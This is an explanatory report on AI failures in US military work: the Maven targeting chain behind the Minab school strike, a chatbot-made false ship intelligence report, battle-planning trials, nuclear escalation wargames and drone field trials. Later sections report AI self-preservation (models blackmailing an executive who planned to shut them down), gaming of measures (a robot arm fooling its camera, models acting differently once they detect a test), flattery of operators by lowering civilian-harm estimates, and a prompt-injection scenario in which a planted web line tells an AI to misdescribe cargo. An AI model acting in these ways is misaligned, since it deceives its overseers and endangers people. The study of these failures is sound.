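Commanders can order a further check called target vetting, but doctrine does not require it. Officials review new imagery and any disagreement over what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Central Command did vet targets before the war. But officials can only review disagreements they can see, and the analyst's doubts about Minab were in a tool that did not feed into the target record.

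### The missing civilian-harm review

After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce harm to civilians. The teams mapped where civilians were before an attack and looked for less risky ways to strike. About 200 people once worked on the program, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of the posts.

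No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. The officials involved in the inquiry blamed the cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. In Allam (2026), *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, current and former officials say that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties from American operations in general over the previous year. Bloomberg's report leaves open whether a review would have saved this school.

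There is a fairly strong case that a civilian-harm team might have found the school. Other reviewers use the military record to decide whether a site belongs on the target list. A team that maps the civilians around a naval compound has to look for nearby homes, clinics and schools, and public information about this school was plentiful. But ten people with 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, and even the full team would have needed some way to choose which files to open.

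### What Maven did and did not do

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the Iran campaign. The more specific claim that Maven recommended the school as a target rests on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. They said that staff entered the site into Maven with its old IRGC label, along with other potential targets, and that it was among the recommended targets for the first day. By their account, Maven ranked an entry that people had already written, rather than discovering the school itself or mistaking its image for a base.

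Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, took the opposite view in March, six months before Bloomberg's reconstruction. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, described the compound as a deliberate target, the kind that staff select in advance and keep on lists for years. They blamed analysts who missed the changes in satellite images or failed to add the school to the database. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a web search or a closer comparison of images could have revealed the school.

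The two accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People put the site on the list and left it there, and the software then helped to move it into the first day's strikes. Albergotti is probably right that software could have found the school, but that does little to support his case unless someone had used it to check. By his account, reviewers would normally send a target for computer image analysis if they noticed something odd, but officials in the inquiry said that some Central Command staff expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

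It is unclear why staff expected Maven to check for stale data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality, but added that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Palantir could therefore be right about its contractual responsibility even if the officials are right about what staff believed. Someone who believes that the software checks for stale data will tend to assume that a target without a warning has passed the check, which is a form of automation bias known as an error of omission.

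No public account describes the software as ordering the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October 2026 that he believed a person made the final decision.

### How a correct program repeats a wrong record

A program that ranks targets relies on what the database lists a site as, which may differ from what the site really is. If the IRGC's navy is high on the list of objectives and the database lists a site as "IRGC naval facility", a high rank is the correct output. If the site is actually something else, the strike is wrong even though the program has no fault to repair. More training images could help the model that labeled clouds as school buses, because it misclassified its input. Retraining would not help here, because somebody has to look at the site again.

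Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem either, because the obvious reference for checking the program's rankings is the official database itself. The program would get a perfect score, and its ranking of the school would count as correct. Combining many sources does not help if they share an error, as the two Patriot batteries may have done in 2003. Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, but any that take a site's identity from MIDB only repeat the MIDB entry.

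Human reviewers can also miss errors when they all rely on the same records. Suppose 10 records are wrong and three reviewers in turn each catch half of the errors they see. If they work from separate evidence, about one error should remain (10 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1.25). If all three read the same file and notice the same things, the second and third reviewers catch nothing new, and five errors remain. The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's findings, reported that confidence in the site's military label stayed high through every stage of review. Each approval may also have reassured the next reviewer.

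Faster targeting makes this problem worse because some checks are harder to speed up than others. A lawyer can read a file faster, but no software at Central Command was then reducing the time needed to get a new satellite image, search Iranian websites or find the analyst who wrote a note in 2019. Under a deadline, staff will tend to keep the checks that only involve reading the existing record and drop those that bring in new evidence, although only new evidence can show that the record is wrong.

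### The UN findings and the American position

On September 17, 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces struck the school and that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports center in Lamerd, where Central Command had denied launching any strikes that day.

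The mission concluded that the failure to update and verify the intelligence on the school went beyond negligence. It found the attack reckless because American forces had fired "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". CNN's report about the ignored alerts supports this finding if commanders dismissed a warning attached to the school's record. If they knew only that many records on a long list were old, the argument for recklessness is weaker, though a court might still accept it. The public accounts do not establish which happened.

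The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it. That would be a different error from relying on an out-of-date record, because a report of someone's whereabouts is current intelligence. Both errors may have contributed.

The Department of Defense declined to comment on the mission's report, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials say the United States does not target civilians. President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American, and in July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have been responsible. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

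Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A base next door would explain why American forces were attacking the area, but not why they hit the school. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the adjacent compound, which suggests that the missiles went where planners had aimed them.

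### An inquiry without a published report

Within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that an independent inquiry was meant to replace it. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led that inquiry and submitted the results in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper told Congress on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end".

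CNN's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews with service members. This secrecy limited public accountability, and it also kept the information from other commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used it.

In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a provision in the House defense bill that would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could avoid this deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing. No news of a release had appeared by early December 2026.

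### What Central Command has changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarizes another Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also have more open-source information about civilian activity and must follow stricter procedures for updating target information before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

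Open sources are the most promising of these additions because they do not depend on the military record. Some targeting specialists want military records compared automatically with public sites such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June. An enemy who knows about the comparison could add a false school to a public map, so a mismatch is better used to prompt human review than to decide the matter automatically.

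The changes also bring a new risk. Before the strike, staff who trusted Maven to detect stale intelligence were mistaken. Maven now detects some of it, which makes that belief harder to correct. Analysts will be tempted to treat the lack of a flag as proof that a site is military, and nobody has published how many wrong records the new checks miss. Testers could measure this by planting known errors in a copy of the database and counting how many the software and its users find.

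Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a site, someone has to enter the correction in MIDB by hand, and nobody did so after 2019.

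## Failures of language models in military staff work

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Armed troops were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

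In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, based on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. In *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the episode to The Daily Beast, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously. The strike on the school in Minab followed from a wrong database entry that people had written years earlier. In the ship case, a new error went from a chatbot to an armed operation without anyone stopping it.

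### From a chatbot's answer to a boarding party

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Retellings of CNN's report differ on what happened next. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of intercepted signals and public information. In The Daily Beast's version, the chatbot combined the two. An analyst who pastes in the material knows what the model was given, but one whose tool searches by itself may not know which documents it used or missed. Either way, somebody who knew which goods have nuclear uses should have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, and apparently nobody did.

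The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the result as the standard kind of document that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable. They trust the format because a trained person has normally weighed the sources before filling it in, but a language model can reproduce the format without weighing the sources. Officials learned only from their later examination that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so the report evidently did not say so prominently.

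Nobody outside the military knows what review the report went through before it circulated. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that it is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had added its own interpretation. If there was no reviewer, the fix is to require one. If a reviewer approved the report, adding a second reviewer would help little unless that person also saw the manifest and the intercepts.

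The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing. Haste was understandable, since a ship can leave the area, and it makes sense to send up aircraft while somebody checks the evidence. But the check came too late. Boarding a Chinese ship based on one report is risky enough to justify asking at once who identified the cargo, and how. Somebody eventually asked and prevented the boarding. Public accounts do not explain what prompted the question. It may have been a routine check, in which case the safeguards barely worked, or one officer's hunch, in which case the next false report might get through.

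CNN's sources said that AI tools had produced similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community, that analysts were under pressure to write faster, and that no single set of rules governed how to check the results. Nobody has published a count of these errors. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial language models, and had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If there were 20 million prompts and one in 100,000 led to a serious error that the user missed, there would be 200 such errors. That error rate is hypothetical, but even a much lower one would leave some for commanders to catch.

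### Ways a language model goes wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Training makes true statements more likely in general, but false ones, known as hallucinations, can be just as fluent, and readers can't tell the two apart by the wording. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 on conversations resembling real use. The model sometimes made up facts and citations, and claimed to have done things it had not done. Newer models do this less. Users can also reduce the problem by making a model answer only from documents they supply and cite the passage it relied on, so that readers can check it.

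Several news outlets called the ship error a hallucination, but CNN's sources said that the chatbot misidentified the material, which may be a different fault. For example, a manifest might list high-strength aluminum tubes, which have civilian uses but can also go into centrifuges for enriching uranium. A clerk can catch an invented item by checking the manifest, but if the model misreads the purpose of the tubes, the clerk will find them listed and pass the report. Catching that error takes an engineer or a specialist in nuclear trade.

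Summarizing can remove a statement's source and its degree of certainty. An analyst might write, "One intercept of unknown reliability suggests the crates may hold centrifuge parts." A model could shorten this to "The crates hold centrifuge parts." Staff work makes the problem worse because each office shortens the text for the next. If each rewriting has a 90% chance of preserving a caveat, the caveat has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five of them. Human staff officers also lose caveats, but they can remember that the original was doubtful, which a model that sees only the latest version cannot do. One remedy is to keep the source and confidence level in separate fields that the software may copy but not rewrite.

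Models are also sensitive to wording. An analyst worried about nuclear smuggling will tend to ask "Which of these items could have a nuclear use?" rather than "What is this ship carrying?", and a truthful answer may include a good deal of ordinary industrial cargo. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that models may tell operators what they want to hear, for instance by lowering an estimate of civilian harm that would get in the way of a mission. Asking the same question in several neutral ways exposes some of these problems, but not errors that the model makes regardless of phrasing.

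An opponent can plant instructions in documents that a chatbot will process, a trick called prompt injection. It works because a chatbot receives its user's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. Somebody who expects American analysts to feed web pages to a chatbot could put a line on a shipping company's site telling any AI that processes it to describe the cargo as farm machinery. This attack needs only a web page, while hiding a truck from a drone requires altering the truck. CNN's sources described the ship report as a mistake and not the result of a trick, but an analyst who gives a chatbot public material along with secret intercepts gives outsiders a way to influence the output.

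A model can pursue something other than what its users asked for, which researchers call misalignment. CNAS describes a robotic arm that learned to grasp objects from the ratings of people watching through a camera. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it had grasped it. In another experiment, a program learned to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went right. Both systems did well by their developers' measures, and only changing the camera angle or moving the coin would show that they had learned the wrong thing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a military version, in which a decision-support system learns to favor low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

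### Medical chatbots and battle plans

Anecdotes and laboratory examples do not show how often such errors occur in staff work. To learn more about medical uses, the Pentagon's AI office ran a crowdsourced test, which it announced in January 2025. Over 200 military clinicians and health analysts looked for ways to make three well-known language models fail at summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as chatbots. They reported over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases.

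That is about four findings per participant, but it is not an error rate. Calculating a rate would require knowing the number of conversations and sorting the findings by seriousness, since a clumsy phrase and a wrong drug dose would each count as one. The test was better suited to discovering kinds of failure than to measuring them. The people looking for errors were the people who would use the tools, which was an advantage because a clinician can recognize a dangerous summary that a software tester would think was good. The office planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future products, which is probably the best use of them.

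The Air Force has come closer to measuring errors. In a series of trials called DASH, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who decide which aircraft and weapons to send against which targets. The Air Force did not identify the companies, and some of the tools may not have been language models. The trials are still informative because the tools wrote courses of action (candidate plans for a commander to choose from), a task that staffs increasingly want language models to do.

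After the first trial, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster without more mistakes. In the second, human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helps lead the program, says the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. For example, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons when the weather was wrong for them.

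The Air Force's own article, published by Air University, is more favorable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the human staff, and that in one case a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had many faults. But if only 70% of the tool's recommendations are valid, about three of every ten plans it gives a commander will not work, and the tool does not identify them.

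Somebody then has to check the software's plans, and that takes most of the time. The human staff needed a little over five minutes to write each plan. If checking a plan takes half as long as writing one, checking ten takes about 27 minutes, and the software goes from 400 times as fast per plan as the staff to about twice as fast. That is still a useful gain, but it depends on staff who know enough about sensors and weather to notice what is missing, and on commanders who wait for them to finish.

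The third trial, in the autumn of 2025, produced the figure that supporters of AI planning quote most often. Six companies and an Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy vessel. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans made by people, who took around 19 minutes.

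In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave several reasons to be careful with that comparison. The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, put them under time pressure and given them about 20 pages of new material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software was also new to the work and got the same briefing, but the company behind the winning tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its program could process them, which nobody did for the human participants.

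The figures also compare the best of several tools with the human operators as a group, so the best human crew presumably did better than 48% and the weakest tool worse than 97%. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which is encouraging but might be expected, since the tools worked from a short, fixed set of documents that people had verified. It was as if the ship analyst had given the chatbot a reliable list of which goods have nuclear uses.

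Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, add that one operator called the software's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. They think AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information while leaving mostly intact the part that coordinates it and answers for it. That would keep the people who can catch a wrong plan, but it may be hard to sustain over many years, since officers usually learn to judge plans by writing them.

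Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. Later trials have been largely inconclusive so far. After a larger two-week experiment in May 2026, Ohlund reported faster decisions, though the analysis was not finished (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a further trial that put a Space Force officer in charge of Air Force battle managers and measured their workload, but it gives no error rates.

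### Simulated crises

Because a tactically valid plan can still start a wider war, several groups have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues simulated eight nations, all run by copies of one model. Over 14 turns, the nations chose actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran the simulation with five different models, three from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Meta. Tech Brew (2024) reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons.

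Those models are now very old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a newer study in which three leading models played 21 games against each other. Each turn, a model had to reflect on the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then act. Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) reports that a side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and that threats of strategic nuclear attack appeared in 76%.

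The main doubt about Payne's 21 games is whether their set-up resembles anything a headquarters would do. The small number of games matters less, because if they were independent, a result of 20 in 21 would be unlikely unless the true rate for that set-up was above about three-quarters. Panda and Reddie accept that Payne's design was innovative, but argue that such games are evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate partly because their training texts contain a great deal of deterrence theory and much less about calming a crisis down.

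*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks in September 2026, reports a different result from a third group. The researchers simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, the countries avoided both war and demonstrations. Then the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

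They attribute the escalation to the objective rather than the model's disposition, but only tentatively, because they ran each version only a few times and their games also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. A menu that includes a nuclear strike may suggest one. Nobody yet knows which difference mattered. A fairly simple experiment would show this by using one model and one crisis, varying the objective and the menu separately, and running each combination a hundred times.

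CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* tested models more broadly but in less depth, on 400 scenarios with more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs written by international relations scholars. It found biases that CSIS thought careful instruction and further training could reduce. Single questions are easy to repeat and compare, but they leave out the turn-by-turn pressure that drove the games toward nuclear use.

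*DoD's AI Balancing Act*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was the most direct reply to the alarming results. The researchers objected that the escalation studies had used off-the-shelf models without adjusting their instructions or training, which a responsible military would not do. In their own study, they found that telling a model to "be cautious" or to "consider de-escalation" significantly reduced escalation. They expected purpose-built systems with proper controls to do better still, and warned that too much skepticism would help less scrupulous competitors.

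The reply is a sound objection to reading a 95% rate of nuclear use as a forecast. The Red and Blue games support it, since a change in the instructions was enough to turn a peaceful game into a nuclear one. The reply is less reassuring about how the military actually uses language models. CNN's sources could not say whether the ship analyst's chatbot was commercial or government, and a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones. If so, staff are using models close to the off-the-shelf ones that the researchers thought unrepresentative.

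If two words of caution can make a model less likely to escalate, a few words of urgency can probably make it more likely to, and orders in a crisis contain many such words. A staff officer who asks for options to settle a dispute "on our terms" is giving roughly the same instruction that led to the nuclear strikes in the Red and Blue games. A cautious model could also play down a real attack. The CFR article gives no figures on how much escalation fell or on whether the cautious models still recognized situations that called for force.

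CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* notes that the usual benchmarks score models on fixed sets of questions and not on live, uncertain decisions, so a high score is weak evidence of performance inside a command system. The objection that escalation games are artificial applies equally to vendors' benchmark results.

### When a better model is not the answer

*Off Target* appeared in March 2026, almost four months after the CFR article, so the article does not respond to it. CNAS mainly argues that the Pentagon should treat misalignment as a separate problem from unreliability. An unreliable system gets better as it becomes more capable, but a system that has learned to pick the wrong targets may only get better at finding them. Its mistakes can also add up because they push in one direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out. It may also pass every test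 its developers set, like the program that went right instead of seeking the coin.

By this standard, the ship report looks like ordinary unreliability. A chatbot with better knowledge of industrial goods would probably have made the mistake less often, and no source suggests that the chatbot involved was pursuing any aim of its own. The public record contains no confirmed case of misalignment in a fielded military system.

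CNAS's evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one from 2025, Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. Each model would learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and leading models regularly tried to blackmail him. CNAS concedes that critics had reason to call such scenarios unrealistic and that models have behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use, but it argues that a failure in a contrived scenario is still a failure and limits what a developer can promise about other situations. That argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't provide an estimate of how often a model would act against the headquarters using it.

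The stronger part of CNAS's case is that tests can make models look better than they are. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated it might be in a test more than 80% of the time in some evaluations, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. Good behavior in a test may therefore be partly due to the model recognizing the test. This means artificial conditions may hide danger, whereas CFR's researchers worried that they exaggerate it.

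Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need models that withhold secrets from some users, help deceive enemies and support the lawful use of force, without behaving this way in other work. CNAS notes that little research has examined whether military settings make misalignment more likely. It recommends test ranges that imitate real military networks, and exercises in which a red team plays a model that has turned against its operators, to see whether the controls would catch it. It also suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. The Pentagon's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their release, discussed in a later section, leaves little time for these measures.

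It warns buyers against their instinct to reject any model whose written reasoning shows that it intends to cheat. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can sometimes find such passages there. If the Pentagon rejected all of these models, developers would have an incentive to train the passages away, and the intention might remain. Inspectors would do better to treat readable reasoning as evidence and judge suppliers by how they deal with what inspectors find.

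### Rules for software that only advises

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that ranks targets or drafts plans for a person to approve. In an IAPS memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this exemption rests on the mistaken idea that such software leaves human judgment intact. By the time a commander sees three options, the software has already discarded the others. They also expect automation bias and a gradual loss of skill among staff who no longer do the analysis themselves.

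They want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. It would require careful human review of every such target at each stage and make units keep readable records of how the software reached its output. They also ask for legal reviews, better training and purchasing standards. Careful review at every stage would take a lot of time in a campaign as fast as the one against Iran, and commanders might sign off quickly just to meet the requirement.

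Most of these rules would not have applied to the ship report, because the analyst's chatbot answered a question about cargo and did not generate a target or recommend an attack. People drew the military conclusion. Rules that start at targeting do not cover errors introduced earlier, in intelligence. The record-keeping requirement would have helped if it had extended to intelligence reports, because an officer could then have traced the nuclear claim to the chatbot in minutes, before any aircraft took off.

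CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) advises commanders to define what a decision-support system is for and keep to that scope, look for gaps and biases in its data, and train its users. Commanders can do this without waiting for a new directive. The advice suits a system that a command buys for a known purpose and can switch off. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose users decide its purpose each time they type a question. A commander could still set limits by type of claim, for example by forbidding any report that identifies weapons material based only on a chatbot's output.

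## Failures of drones and uncrewed boats in field trials

A drone or an uncrewed boat carries its battery, processor, cameras and radio into heat, wind and salt water, and the failure of any of these parts can end a mission. Most of the publicized failures in American field trials in 2025 and 2026 seem to have been hardware failures, such as a battery too hot to charge, or integration failures, in which each part works by itself but the parts do not work together. Fewer seem to have been model failures, in which the model receives good data and still gives a wrong answer.

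### Boats that stopped in the water

In May 2025 the US Navy held an exercise off California with uncrewed boats running Lattice, the defense company Anduril's program for coordinating groups of machines. More than a dozen boats did not follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarized The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that the boats had entered a fail-safe mode, which software switches to when it detects a problem.

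Stopping is sensible on a test range, where crews can recover an idle boat. Martin Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives the company's account of what appears to be the same event, in which crews towed several boats to shore because of a software fault that engineers fixed before testing resumed. In a war, an idle vessel is easy to capture. Brandi Vincent's *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'* (2026) reports that an older Anduril underwater drone had already stopped working when Iran seized it near the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026.

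Two other accidents in 2025 were more violent. David Jeans of Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California in July. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from competing manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention.

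A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris stood by its product, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, so the pause does not prove that L3Harris was at fault.

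In a hypothetical example of such a breakdown, one company builds the boat and its engine controller, and another writes the program that decides where the boat goes. The program sends a speed of 20 in knots, but the controller interprets the number as meters per second, which is about 39 knots. If the controller has a speed limit, it rejects the command and the boat sits idle. If it has no limit, the boat suddenly accelerates. A video of either failure would not reveal the mismatched units that caused it.

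Public accounts of the collision do not establish why the second boat failed to avoid the stalled one, which was stationary. Its sensors or its model may have missed the stalled boat, or it may have relied on position reports that the stalled boat was no longer sending, which would be another integration failure.

### Anduril's reply

Several other Anduril products had accidents that year. In January a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany. In August a test of a counter-drone system in Oregon started a 22-acre fire, The Daily Upside reported. In November Altius drones crashed twice in Air Force tests, one falling about 2.4 kilometers.

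Anduril blamed the Ghost X crash on a rotor malfunction that it has since repaired, according to Mid Bay News, a local outlet in Florida. Army officials in that exercise thought the drone did well overall but needed better power management in extreme cold. The cause of the Oregon fire is less clear. RazomUA reports only that a drone crashed, which could have resulted from a bad sensor reading, a control fault or a failed motor.

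Anduril published a blog post about its failures after Reuters asked it for comment, according to DroneXL (2025). The company acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot" and called failures an unavoidable part of development. It wrote that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that journalists had picked out a handful of setbacks. As an example of a useful test, it described a routine check that found a software fault making an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. Anduril also argued that large exercises are the right place to find problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

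Much of Anduril's argument is persuasive. A company that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently, and the launch-tube fault could have injured somebody if the check had not caught it. The argument is weaker for the drone boats, because engineers can often find a mismatch between two programs by connecting two computers on a bench, which is much cheaper than sending a dozen boats to sea. It does hold for faults that appear only with many boats and poor radio links.

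Anduril has not published a list of its tests with their results, so nobody outside the company can check whether failures were as rare as it suggests. It reported that one brigade flew Ghost X for more than 200 hours and "performed 300 percent more effectively" against a mock enemy than units without it. These figures do not show how often Ghost X failed or how it compares with another drone.

### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

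The US Army's Project Convergence exercise in July 2026 tested many companies' equipment under the same conditions. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations at Fort Irwin, California, from July 20 to 29. A US division fought mock battles against a resident regiment that could choose its own tactics. The division used a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network meant to give commanders and soldiers one shared set of data.

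Heat caused problems throughout. Officers put the temperature at about 43°C, and Britain's Telegraph reported a peak of 50.5°C. According to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site summarizing the Wall Street Journal's October report, servers overheated, batteries ran down and would not recharge, and soldiers wrapped antennas in T-shirts soaked in ice water. Many lithium-ion chargers stop when cells get hot, because charging hot cells damages them, so a desert unit can run out of usable batteries even when it has electricity.

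DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days with the troops, reports that heat was a problem for Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone. Sgt. Ramontez Bennett had to keep it moving because it overheated if it stayed in the air too long while he searched for targets. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was working on the software, cooling and operating procedures. A different, water-cooled drone flew day and night.

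The company lists the Bolt-M's range as more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far. Some of the difference came from shared airspace rather than faults. The division's other aircraft were also flying, so soldiers had short windows and chose to make more flights rather than longer ones. Wind and high ridges also cut radio links, and scouts sometimes carried an antenna to a new hill mid-flight, although moving could expose them. Jamming disturbed the video until operators flew higher.

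Weight limited the scouts too. On the first day, one team tried to carry a drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post. The climb exhausted them, so they settled on two batteries. The drone had no defects, but with two batteries the team could fly it far less than its designers intended.

The exercise revealed little about how good the drones' AI was. Some drones could track a target or fly home automatically, but soldiers identified targets themselves from the video. According to Minval's summary, the Journal reported that the drones were not fully autonomous and that AI did not help the operators. Anduril told DefenseScoop that the Bolt-M was connected to the new command network, but none of the soldiers it interviewed said their drones were connected.

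Much of the equipment was still useful. One platoon leader, down to a single armored vehicle and a few soldiers, used drones to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing his team. In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, praised the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions. Officials said data sharing had cut the time for planning missions and briefing units by two-thirds, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, another summary of the Journal's report.

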